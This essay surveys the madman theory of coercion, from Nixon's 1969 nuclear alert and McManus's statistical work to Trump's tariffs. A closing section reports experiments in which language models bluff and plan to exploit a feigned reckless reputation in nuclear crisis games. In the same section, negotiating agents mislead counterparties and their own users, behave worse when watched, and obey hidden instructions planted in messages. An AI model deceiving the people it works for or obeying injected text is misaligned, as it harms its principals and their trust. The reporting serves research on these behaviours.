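When Nixon took office in January 1969, he wanted North Vietnam to withdraw its troops from the South as American troops left. Burr and Kimball describe a series of threats he and Kissinger hoped would achieve this. In the spring the US Navy began practising mine-laying in the Philippines, so that Hanoi would expect a blockade of its main port, Haiphong. The exercise failed to intimidate Hanoi. In July Nixon asked Jean Sainteny, a French intermediary, to warn the North Vietnamese that without a solution by 1 November he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force".

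Nixon also used go-betweens who could reach Hanoi or Moscow. Burr and Kimball (2002), in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, report that he told Romania's president in August that he did not make idle threats. In late September he made a prearranged call to Kissinger during Kissinger's meeting with the Soviet ambassador, so that the ambassador would hear that the train had left the station and was heading down the tracks.

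Nixon's staff were preparing an attack, so these threats were not pure bluff. Their plan, Duck Hook, began in July as an operation to mine Haiphong and grew to include heavy bombing. A paper from mid-September listed nuclear strikes on mountain passes and on railway lines to China. But Nixon cancelled the attack in October. He was worried about the antiwar protests planned for that month and the next. Melvin Laird, his defence secretary, had also criticised the military's version of the plan, warning that the US might lose over 100 aircraft in five days without a decisive result.

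Nixon ordered a secret worldwide nuclear alert instead of an attack. It ran from 13 to 30 October. Bomber crews stopped their training flights so that more aircraft would be ready for war. Warships manoeuvred in waters from the Atlantic to the Sea of Japan, and a destroyer followed a Soviet merchant ship bound for Haiphong. In the alert's last few days, bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew over eastern Alaska.

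The White House hid this from the American public and allies, but wanted Moscow to see it. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Test of U S Military Readiness* (1969), a memo to Nixon, Laird promised actions that would be "discernible to the Soviets but not threatening", an odd aim given that Nixon wanted to look out of control.

Historians disagree about how certain the alert's purpose is. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, interpret it as a signal to Moscow and Hanoi that Nixon would do whatever was necessary to end the war. Two documents published by Burr and Kimball support this. Haldeman wrote in his diary on 17 October that Kissinger had told him of "signal-type activity" around the world to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. The Pentagon's instructions were to show the Soviet Union that the United States was preparing for any eventuality around 1 November, the deadline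 Nixon had given Hanoi.

State Department historians concluded that the documents offer "no definitive explanation" for the alert, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). Vietnam still seems the most likely reason, but nobody has published an order in which Nixon gives it.

### What Moscow and Hanoi noticed

The Soviets saw at least part of the alert. Burr and Kimball cite a Pentagon report of 22 October that the Soviet navy had noticed American ships moving in the Gulf of Aden. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended continuing the exercise there, presumably so that the Soviets would keep noticing. An American drone also filmed the merchant ship's crew noticing the destroyer behind them.

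The Soviets could have seen a ship without understanding why it was there. A CIA memo of 27 October, published by the National Security Archive, listed Soviet and Chinese military moves that might have been reactions to the alert. The agency had trouble linking them to it because there were also crises in Lebanon and Somalia, a military exercise in the Aegean and an American nuclear command exercise called High Heels. Soviet analysts may have had similar trouble telling which American moves were meant as messages.

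There is even less evidence about Hanoi. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on a Pentagon meeting planned for 20 October shows that, a week into the alert, Laird's staff were still asking whether the Soviets or the North Vietnamese had detected it and what effect it was having.

Neither government gave Nixon what he wanted. A summary by the National Security Archive finds little declassified evidence that the Soviets paid attention, and suggests that they may have thought the alert was a bluff. They did not change their policy on Vietnam. Nixon's 1 November deadline passed without the attack he had threatened, and he and Kissinger turned to a slower strategy of withdrawing American troops while building up the South Vietnamese army.

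The alert shows that signalling madness can be difficult, but it is a poor test of what happens when the other side believes the signal. Nixon's orders had to pass through many people who did not share his aims. According to *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, officials fought some orders and ignored others, while commanders carried out some more vigorously than Nixon had asked because that suited their own organisations. Most commanders didn't know what the alert was for. The signal that reached Moscow therefore partly reflected the officers' own priorities.

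Secrecy made the threat weaker too. In the bluffing game, Ben concedes more often when the bluffer loses more from a failed bluff. Nixon kept the alert secret, so he could end it without the public knowing he had tried to frighten anyone.

But the alert carried some risk, because even a sane bluffer who plans to stop short of war can cause one by accident. A defence intelligence official warned that the Soviets might intercept a practice message about using nuclear weapons while watching real bombers prepare. Laird then cut the High Heels exercise back to officials in the Washington area.

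In a 2017 book, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined attempts to coerce opponents with nuclear weapons. According to McManus's summary, they found that Nixon, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the leaders of North Korea all failed to persuade their opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. This is evidence against the madman strategy as a practical plan, but it leaves open whether a leader benefits once others do think he is mad.

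### Four ways to seem mad

McManus argues that the answer depends on two features of the madness others see. The first is whether they think the leader calculates rationally from extreme preferences or sometimes doesn't weigh the consequences at all. Extreme preferences can include an unusual liking for risk as well as fanatical goals. The second is whether the madness is limited to certain issues or provocations, or applies to everything.

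This table illustrates with numbers why she expects different effects. As before, Ben loses 1 by conceding and 5 in a war. The cases are McManus's, but the chances of war are invented.

| What others believe about the leader | McManus's case | Chance of war if Ben refuses | Chance of war if Ben concedes | Ben's average loss if he refuses | Ben's average loss if he concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
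| Extreme preferences on one issue | Hitler over the Sudetenland | 100% | 0% | 5 | 1 |
| Loses his temper when provoked | Khrushchev over Berlin | 30% | 0% | 1.5 | 1 |
| Extreme preferences on everything | Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush | 100% | 90% | 5 | 5.5 |
| May attack at any time, on a whim | Muammar al-Qaddafi against Ronald Reagan | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 2 |

Ben concedes in the first two rows and refuses in the last two. McManus predicts that extreme preferences on one issue will help a leader most, because they make him almost certain to carry out his threat and give Ben little to fear after conceding. A leader with a temper gains less. If Ben thought the chance of an outburst was only 15 percent, he would lose 0.75 on average by refusing, so he would refuse.

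The last two rows are versions of the assurance problem. Saddam will soon want something else even if Ben concedes, so Ben may prefer to fight before Saddam gets stronger. Qaddafi may attack no matter what Ben does.

McManus's account of the Sudetenland crisis shows that the kind of madness an opponent sees can matter a great deal. In September 1938 Britain and France let Hitler take this largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. British officials had been calling him mad for some time. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, described him as "half mad" early that month, and Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, called him a madman "for all practical purposes". But after meeting Hitler, Chamberlain told his cabinet he had seen no signs of insanity. McManus argues that British officials thought Hitler had extreme preferences but calculated rationally, and that they believed, or at least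 hoped, that he was extreme only about uniting Germans.

This hope ended in March 1939, when Hitler occupied Prague, where most people were not German. Britain soon promised to defend Poland. Hitler had moved from the first row of the table to the third. He had gained by seeming to want only one thing, and he could not keep up that impression once he demanded something else.

McManus classes Khrushchev as someone others thought might lash out if provoked, a kind of madness she considers potentially helpful, but he is also on Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of leaders whose nuclear threats weren't convincing. Both descriptions can be right if his opponents thought an outburst was possible but not very likely. McManus also cites Seanon Wong's evidence from the Berlin crisis that anger from a usually stoic leader can influence an opponent.

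The cases make the theory plausible but don't test it. McManus chose famous crises from a small number of well-documented ones, knowing how each had ended. She acknowledges that other factors also shaped the outcomes. Chamberlain had many reasons to avoid war in 1938 besides his opinion of Hitler's sanity.

### Counting disputes

McManus (2019) avoided the problem of hand-picked crises by carrying out the first large-sample statistical test of the Madman Theory, in *Crazy Like a Fox*. She measured each leader's reputation for madness from the language of news reports. Most leaders had no such reputation. In her main sample, the leader had a slight reputation for madness in 12 percent of observations and a strong one in only half a percent.

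She then looked at two outcomes. The first was deterrence, meaning whether another state started a dispute with the leader by threatening, displaying or using force. The second was crisis bargaining, meaning whether the target of a dispute the leader started responded with threats or force of its own. McManus counts a dispute as a success for the leader if the target did not respond this way.

The figures here come from McManus (2020), a correction to *Crazy Like a Fox* published under the same title, which fixed an error in the variable for relative military power. The corrected deterrence test has 62,384 observations, each pairing two leaders in a particular year, and the crisis test has 759. The next table converts McManus's main estimates into probabilities for an otherwise average case.

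| Outcome | No reputation for madness | Slight reputation | Strong reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another state starts a dispute with the leader in a given year | 0.7% | 1.1% | 6% |
| The target fights back when the leader starts a dispute | 42% | 35% | 59% |
| The leader fights back when another state starts a dispute | 42% | 34% | 22% |

The two effects of a slight reputation in the crisis rows are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The others are statistically significant.

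A strong reputation for madness therefore seems to attract disputes instead of deterring them. This is the firmest result because it remained significant in every version of the test that McManus reports, including one that used only non-US news sources. In crises, a strong reputation also made targets more likely to fight back, the opposite of what a madman would want. Surprisingly, the last row shows that leaders whom others considered very mad were less likely than average to fight back themselves. Their opponents may have misjudged them or picked disputes in which fighting back was hopeless.

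The crisis estimate for leaders with a strong reputation for madness is based on few cases, because they started only about 2 percent of the 759 disputes, or around 15. The effect disappeared when McManus averaged reputations over five or ten years instead of using the previous year's.

### When slight madness helped

McManus found one group of leaders who seemed to benefit from a slight reputation for madness, those whose state had less than about 40 percent of the two states' combined military power. The reputation made their targets less likely to fight back. The benefit faded for stronger states. The correction mattered most for this finding because it substantially changed the estimated effect of relative power.

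The assurance problem could explain this pattern. A strong state can exploit a concession by attacking again, so conceding is more frightening when its leader seems mad. If a weak state's leader seems slightly mad, his threat becomes more believable, but he has less power to demand much more later. Consistent with this, a strong reputation for madness did more harm in crises the more powerful the leader's state was relative to its opponent.

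But the deterrence results do not fit the assurance explanation, because a reputation for madness did more harm to deterrence when the leader's state was relatively weak. One possible reason is that a weak state with an alarming leader is a tempting target, whether or not other states believe his promises. McManus concludes that support for the assurance explanation is mixed. The evidence that power changes the effect of slight madness in crises is also weaker than researchers usually require, though the benefit for the weakest states is statistically significant.

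### Reputations that follow from behaviour

These estimates would be misleading if leaders got a reputation for madness by doing things that also cause disputes. A dictator who invades his neighbour will look mad in the newspapers and face foreign armies, but the armies come because of the invasion, not his reputation. To reduce this risk, McManus used each leader's reputation from the year before, accounted for disputes the leader had recently started, and in one test compared only similar cases. Even with these precautions, a strong reputation for madness attracted disputes.

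Such adjustments can't remove the problem entirely. Of the 20 observations with the most influence on the deterrence results, 12 involve Saddam Hussein, and eight of those are from 1991 or 1992. He invaded Kuwait in August 1990, so his reputation for that year already reflected the invasion that led to war in 1991. Counting the disputes he had started doesn't capture how serious that one was.

The data may also omit some of the strategy's successes. If a leader seems so dangerous that others give him what he wants before he makes any threat, no dispute appears in the record. McManus tried to correct for how states get into disputes and still found that a strong reputation made resistance more likely, but statistical adjustment cannot recover concessions that nobody recorded.

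The data also provide little evidence about pretending. Leaders count as mad if they seemed mad to journalists, whether or not they were, so those who feigned madness and fooled nobody count as sane. If many attempts fail, as Nixon's apparently did, the benefit of trying is smaller than even the best results for slight madness suggest.

### Treaties with leaders thought mad

Other states can respond to a frightening leader by seeking a nonaggression pact, in which states promise not to use force against each other. Statistical research combining McManus's measure with treaty records has found that leaders with a strong reputation for madness are more likely to sign these pacts. A moderate reputation has no such effect, and the effect of a strong one is smaller when the other state is far away or has many allies.

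This is what we would expect from the assurance problem. A state that fears being attacked even after it concedes has reason to ask for a commitment, and a leader isolated by his reputation has reason to offer one. But the states most likely to ask are neighbours that already expect trouble, so it is hard to separate the effect of the reputation from the effect of the danger.

Signing a pact to guard against a leader who really is reckless also does little to stop him. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Hitler in August 1939, and he invaded the country less than two years later. Saudi Arabia signed one with Saddam Hussein in 1989. The next year he invaded Kuwait, and the Saudis joined the coalition against him.

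### Trump's tariffs and the bombing of Iran

Donald Trump has praised unpredictability more openly than Nixon did. McManus quotes him telling reporters in 2016 that "we need unpredictability". She also notes that in 2019 he took credit for bringing North Korea to the negotiating table with an approach that others had called crazy. Some commentators agreed that his reputation would be an asset. The political scientist Stephen Walt replied that it is hard to find leaders who were thought mad and succeeded in foreign policy.

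Two episodes from Trump's second term have revived the argument. On 2 April 2025 he announced new tariffs on imports from almost every country. A week later he suspended most of the higher rates for 90 days but raised those on China, which had retaliated. In May the United States and China both cut their tariffs, and over the summer Japan and the European Union accepted deals that left American tariffs on their exports higher than before. In June, when reporters asked whether he would join Israel's attack on Iran, Trump said that nobody knew what he was going to do. A few days later, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

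Those who think the strategy works can make a reasonable case from these events. Japan and the European Union accepted terms they are very unlikely to have offered a predictable president, perhaps because they could not rule out something worse. After the bombing of Iran, other governments had more reason to take Trump's military threats seriously.

Critics can point out that Trump paused the tariffs after financial markets fell sharply, which suggested that he did mind the economic damage, and that China won lower rates after retaliating. A president also doesn't need to seem mad to threaten tariffs, because tariffs do far less damage than a war and the United States is a very large market. The critics' case is stronger on Iran. A coercive threat succeeds when the other side gives in before the threat is carried out, and Trump carried his out. Israel had also begun its attack two days before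 American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet, which gave Iran reason to doubt that talking would keep it safe.

None of this shows whether foreign governments thought Trump was irrational, willing to take risks or simply powerful. Their private assessments would help settle the question, as cabinet records do for Chamberlain, but most will stay secret for years. The loss of support at home that Schwartz found in his survey experiments is also hard to separate, in Trump's case, from opposition to the tariffs or the bombing themselves.

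It is even harder to tell whether the volatility is an act. LSE's *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a Madman advantage*, an article based on an early version of McManus's statistical study, left this question open during Trump's first term. The answer matters because a leader who only seems mad may gain from the impression, while one who is mad will probably also make strategic mistakes. Historians can say with some confidence that Nixon was pretending only because they have read what he and his staff said in private. The Pentagon's main file on his 1969 alert remained classified until August 2002.

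## Experiments with language models

Language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue any text they receive, called a prompt. Researchers can set up a crisis or a sale just by describing it in the prompt, and can then run it hundreds of times. They can also put a model in a leader's place and have it write out its private reasoning before every move, whereas historians waited decades to read what Nixon's staff had said in private.

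This convenience makes recklessness harder to interpret. A model that threatens war may be bluffing. It may also be playing a reckless character from the prompt, much as Carl would follow Ana's instructions, or it may have acquired a lasting preference for risk in training.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. All three companies have since released newer models.

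On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's signals and actions only afterwards. A signal therefore couldn't affect the opponent's choice on that turn, but it could shape what the opponent expected later.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Each action had a hidden score between −95 and 1,000. The side whose action scored higher usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

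These rules reward recklessness. In the bluffing game, Ben concedes when he expects refusing to leave him worse off. Here, conceding loses territory, while destruction matters mainly because it weakens a side's forces. This makes it less surprising that no model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions in Payne's 21 games. The mildest action any of them took was to pull its forces back to their positions before the crisis.

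| Model | Action matched signal | Action more aggressive | Action less aggressive | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The wins exclude games that a model played against itself. An action counts as matching if it scored within 50 points of the signal.

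A bluffer's signals should be more aggressive than its actions. This was true of Gemini in about a quarter of its turns and of GPT-5.2 in about 15 percent. Claude more often acted more aggressively than it had signaled. Its small moves usually matched its signals, but 70 percent of its actions scoring between 200 and 500 exceeded them. Payne sorted these figures by the action taken, which exaggerates the pattern, because a very aggressive action is likely to exceed the signal that came with it. Even so, Claude seems to have feigned moderation more often than recklessness.

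Threats seldom made opponents back down. The models issued 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out. Claude made 34, with almost the same success rate, 29 percent. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of all nuclear moves, including those that were only signals. After nuclear strikes, the rate was lower, but Payne gives it as 18 percent in one place and 14 percent in another. These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

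Believing a threat did not make the models more careful either. Claude's opponents usually found it credible, but its game against a copy of itself reached nuclear weapons on turn four and ended on turn seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other's signals, and played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. Each pairing played only one game, so this is only suggestive, but it fits a contest in which credibility gives neither side a reason to concede.

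### Playing the madman

Payne wrote recklessness into one of the two roles. The prompt described one country's leader as unpredictable, dramatic and highly tolerant of risk. The other side's intelligence briefing described this leader as erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. The model playing this leader started with instructions to be reckless and a reputation for it. Every model played both roles at different times.

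Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns, compared with 14 percent for Claude and almost none for GPT-5.2. "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait," it wrote in one game. But some similar passages come from the first turn, before the model had done anything to earn a reputation. Claude, playing the unpredictable leader against a copy of itself, also mentioned its "unpredictable reputation" on the first turn, which it can only have got from the prompt.

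Payne points out that each model kept its own style in both roles. This is evidence that the models differ, but it does not show whether any of them would have tried the madman strategy without the briefing.

The models' responses to accidents are better evidence of feigning. Each nuclear move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into a more extreme one, and only the side that made the move knew the escalation was accidental. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent probably now thought it "more risk-prone than I actually am", and that it would use this "madman" perception to secure its gains. GPT-5.2 also wrote that an accident had opened a "madman" window. Claude once drew the opposite conclusion and expressed concern that an accident had revealed its reluctance to deliberately escalate.

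In the Gemini passage, the model distinguishes its own attitude to risk from the one its opponent sees, and plans to profit from the difference. The record of this passage is not entirely reliable, because Payne dates it to turn 16 of a game that Gemini played against itself, but that game lasted nine turns according to his table. A model also may not act for the reasons it writes down. Payne had the models write their assessments and then read them before choosing, which makes it more likely that the assessments influenced the choices but doesn't prove it.

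Gemini played unpredictably and won four of its 12 games against the other models. Opponents rated its signals "not credible" 21 percent of the time, compared with 8 or 9 percent for the others. But Gemini was also the worst of the three at predicting its opponents' moves, so its poor record may have had little to do with its reputation.

### Recklessness or desperation?

GPT-5.2 lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but won six of eight games with one. In a typical game without a deadline, its most aggressive action was to move tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, its most aggressive action was typically a threat to destroy cities, or something close to that.

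In one contest, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win everything, and GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that there was no later turn in which to recover and that the alternative to using nuclear weapons was "certain strategic defeat". It then launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

A cautious player might have done the same. If a player can only win everything or lose everything, caution gives them no reason to hold back. This is the case when two people divide lottery tickets for a single prize. GPT-5.2 may have had nothing to lose, like Ana when she owes $60 tonight.

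The prompts for the deadline games were also more alarming. According to one, success required decisive nuclear action, and another included the words "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

GPT-5.2's earlier bluffs may have helped it as well. In one game it signalled a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional attack. On the next turn it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not doing what it said. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned this. Similarly, in the bluffing game, Ben resists some people who really are reckless because so many others are bluffing.

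The prospect of defeat can also affect how a model treats risk. An earlier study by the same researcher, *An analysis of AI decision under risk* (2025), found that language models, like people, often take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. The way a choice was described affected the models' decisions more in military scenarios than in civilian ones.

But a threat to survival can make a model avoid danger instead. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put models in a simulated world where they died if they ran out of energy. When resources were extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked others at rates above 80 percent. When models were told to fetch treasure through deadly poison, compliance fell from 100 percent to 33 percent. Attacking for food and avoiding the poison both help an agent survive, so neither is good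 evidence of a preference for risk.

### Nuclear advice without an opponent

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a state should do in 151 scenarios. In 76 of these, the model had to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers asked each question five times, with the options in random order.

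Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of these answers. They recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. In Payne's tournament, by contrast, 95 percent of games reached the level of a nuclear strike.

Part of this difference comes from counting games instead of decisions. A player who used nuclear weapons on 2 percent of turns would do so at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. Payne's count also includes threats to destroy cities, which rank above limited nuclear strikes on his scale. His scoring rules and an opponent who was also escalating may account for much of the rest.

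The gap between threats and use in the benchmark does not establish that the models tend to bluff. They answered each question separately, with no opponent to deceive, and nobody asked them what they would do if a threat failed.

The benchmark provides better evidence of assigned recklessness. In otherwise identical scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible had a smaller effect. It raised the rate by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT and GLM, and made no significant difference for the other five models. Models may associate a country's name with its reputation for recklessness or with its actual nuclear policy. When advising China, for example, some models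 cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

Some of the apparent recklessness was inconsistency. The models gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, 78 percent were to questions that it answered without nuclear weapons on other tries. Ben would learn little from one such answer about how the model would act the next time.

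Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, had Mistral-7B, a small model, play eight countries over 14 simulated days and found two simple ways to reduce escalation. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting added fewer than 50 words to the prompt and cut the score by 57 percent. A short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent.

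The study covers one model, with ten simulations per setting, and newer models may respond differently. But if a few words in a prompt can make a model act more calmly, it can probably be prompted to act more boldly too. Ana could then give an AI delegate almost any temperament. Ben would have little reason to believe the delegate had that temperament unless he could read its prompt and be sure that Ana would not change it.

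### Agents that haggle for people

In NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games that Bianchi and colleagues published in 2024, models that pretended to be desperate earned 20 percent more against GPT-4. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and it may have been unusually easy to sway this way.

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used some of the same games to study agents that bargain for someone else. Some agents received a written description of what their user wanted. Others had to ask the user, played by another language model, and could ask again during the negotiation. The experiment covered seven games, eight models and 11,200 negotiations.

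The agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 3 percent of negotiations when the user was absent and 17 percent when the user was present. In one case, the user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". Unlike Schelling's house buyer, the agents had made no bet that would make such claims true.

Agents behaved worse when their users were present. They misled or improperly pressured the other side, or proposed terms outside the scope of the talks, in 5.5 percent of negotiations with a user present and 2.6 percent without one. For instance, one agent threatened to turn to other buyers in a game that had none. Longer negotiations explained only about a third of the difference.

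Agents also misled or improperly pressured their own users in 14 percent of negotiations, with rates ranging from under 2 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The users could not see what their agents told the other side, so these results do not show how agents behave under supervision.

Agents with a user present won almost 14 percent more on average. They generally opened with more ambitious offers and conceded in smaller steps. The deception seems to have contributed little. False limits correlated only weakly (0.08) with an agent's winnings, and the other kinds of misconduct had almost no correlation. When the user answered every question with "I'll leave it to you", the extra winnings disappeared but much of the misconduct remained, so the user's advice probably accounts for most of the gain.

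An AI delegate can also harm its principal by revealing too much. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models in simulated disputes and sales against a rule-based counterparty. In 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, depending on the model, the delegate revealed the worst terms its principal would accept.

Suppose Ana would settle for a refund of $40 and could get at most $100. On average, a careful program that Liu wrote by hand captured 70 percent of the gap between two such amounts, which would bring her $82. If the program also stated her limit, she would get $40, because the counterparty's rules make it offer exactly the stated limit and no more. Liu notes that AI counterparties today often fail to exploit such information.

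Liu also tried a program that played "hardball" and never conceded. The counterparty walked away in 97 percent of scenarios. Once the talks reach their fifth turn, the counterparty leaves if it has received two consecutive proposals far beyond anything it could accept. It cannot learn to fear a stubborn opponent, so the experiment tests stubbornness without the reputation that is supposed to make it effective.

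Ben may be able to make a bold AI delegate meek without bribing it, by hiding an instruction in a message. In some of Liu's scenarios, the counterparty's message contained a hidden instruction, such as an order to accept the offer or reveal personal details. The models obeyed in 5 to 57 percent of these cases.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Deal, a week-long trial that Anthropic held in December 2025, in which Claude agents bargained over real goods for about 70 employees. The employees told the agents what they wanted to buy or sell, what prices they hoped for and how they wanted to negotiate. The agents closed 186 deals worth over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

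A timid person in such a market can ask for a tough negotiator and never has to face the other side. But according to Liu, in Anthropic's trials of this kind, better models got different prices and users did not notice. Someone who can't tell how well her agent has done will find it hard to learn whether aggressive instructions help.

### When nobody can hide a limit

Erdogan and colleagues also ran their own experiments with ten models to see what happens when agents know each other's limits and so can't bluff about them. In one game, a buyer and a seller took turns proposing a price. They knew either only that a profitable deal was possible or exactly what the goods were worth to each of them. The researchers scored the results with Nash's product of gains, scaled so that an even split scores 1 and no deal scores 0.

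Full information raised GPT-6 Sol's score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. Two bargainers dividing $100 would score 0.17 if they always split it $95.50 to $4.50, or if they split it evenly 17 percent of the time and otherwise failed to agree.

In another game, three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. Suppose Ben would sell for as little as $40 and Ana would pay up to $80. If both know this, he may ask for $75 while she offers $45, so they miss a deal that could have suited both. When Claude Opus 5.5 played every buyer and seller, the traders achieved 95 percent of the possible gains if they knew only how the traders ranked, and 64 percent if they knew everyone's exact price limits. For Grok 4.7, the figure fell from 97 to 62 percent.

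These failures resemble those of two tough delegates, but the researchers had told the agents only to maximise their own gains, not to be reckless.

### Measured and trained caution

Researchers can test whether a model is really risk-averse by offering it gambles with stated odds, as they do with people. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested 30 models and found attitudes ranging from risk-averse to risk-loving. Training the models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more cautious. Too much of this training made their investment forecasts so cautious that someone relying on them might invest far too little.

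Payne suspects that similar training explains GPT-5.2's restraint when it had no deadline. People who rate a model's answers may reward it for avoiding aggression, which would teach it to avoid escalation even when escalation would help it win. He says he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI.

More targeted training can make a model more or less willing to take risks. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-4o on economic choices that consistently favoured either the riskier or the safer option. Unlike a change made by a prompt, the effect lasted beyond a single conversation. The training examples never described the pattern, but the models could describe it afterwards, so Ben could ask such a model about its risk attitude, though it might lie.

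Anyone who wants to pay risk-averse AIs to cooperate needs to know whether caution learned from small gambles extends to enormous ones. In July 2026 Zhang and co-authors studied this by training Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to be risk-averse at low stakes and testing it at very high stakes, where the largest prizes have to be hypothetical.

In Holt and Laury's experiments, multiplying real prizes by up to 90 made people much more cautious, but multiplying imaginary prizes made little difference. A language model that chooses $40 over a gamble usually receives nothing, so its choice mainly shows which answer its training has made likely. The models in the crisis games and simulated negotiations weren't paid either. Project Deal involved real goods and money, but they belonged to the people, not their agents.

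### Has a model made itself bolder?

None of these experiments shows a model changing its own risk attitude to get better terms. Lasting changes in attitude occurred only when researchers retrained a model, and they did not do so to help it bargain.

To test for self-modification, researchers would have to give a model a way to change itself, such as choosing the examples for its own further training. Its opponent would need to see the change before they bargained. The researchers would also have to offer the model lotteries before and after the change, including some unrelated to the negotiation, and judge the deal by the model's original preferences. A model that merely wrote a prompt telling a copy to bargain more boldly in its place would be delegating.
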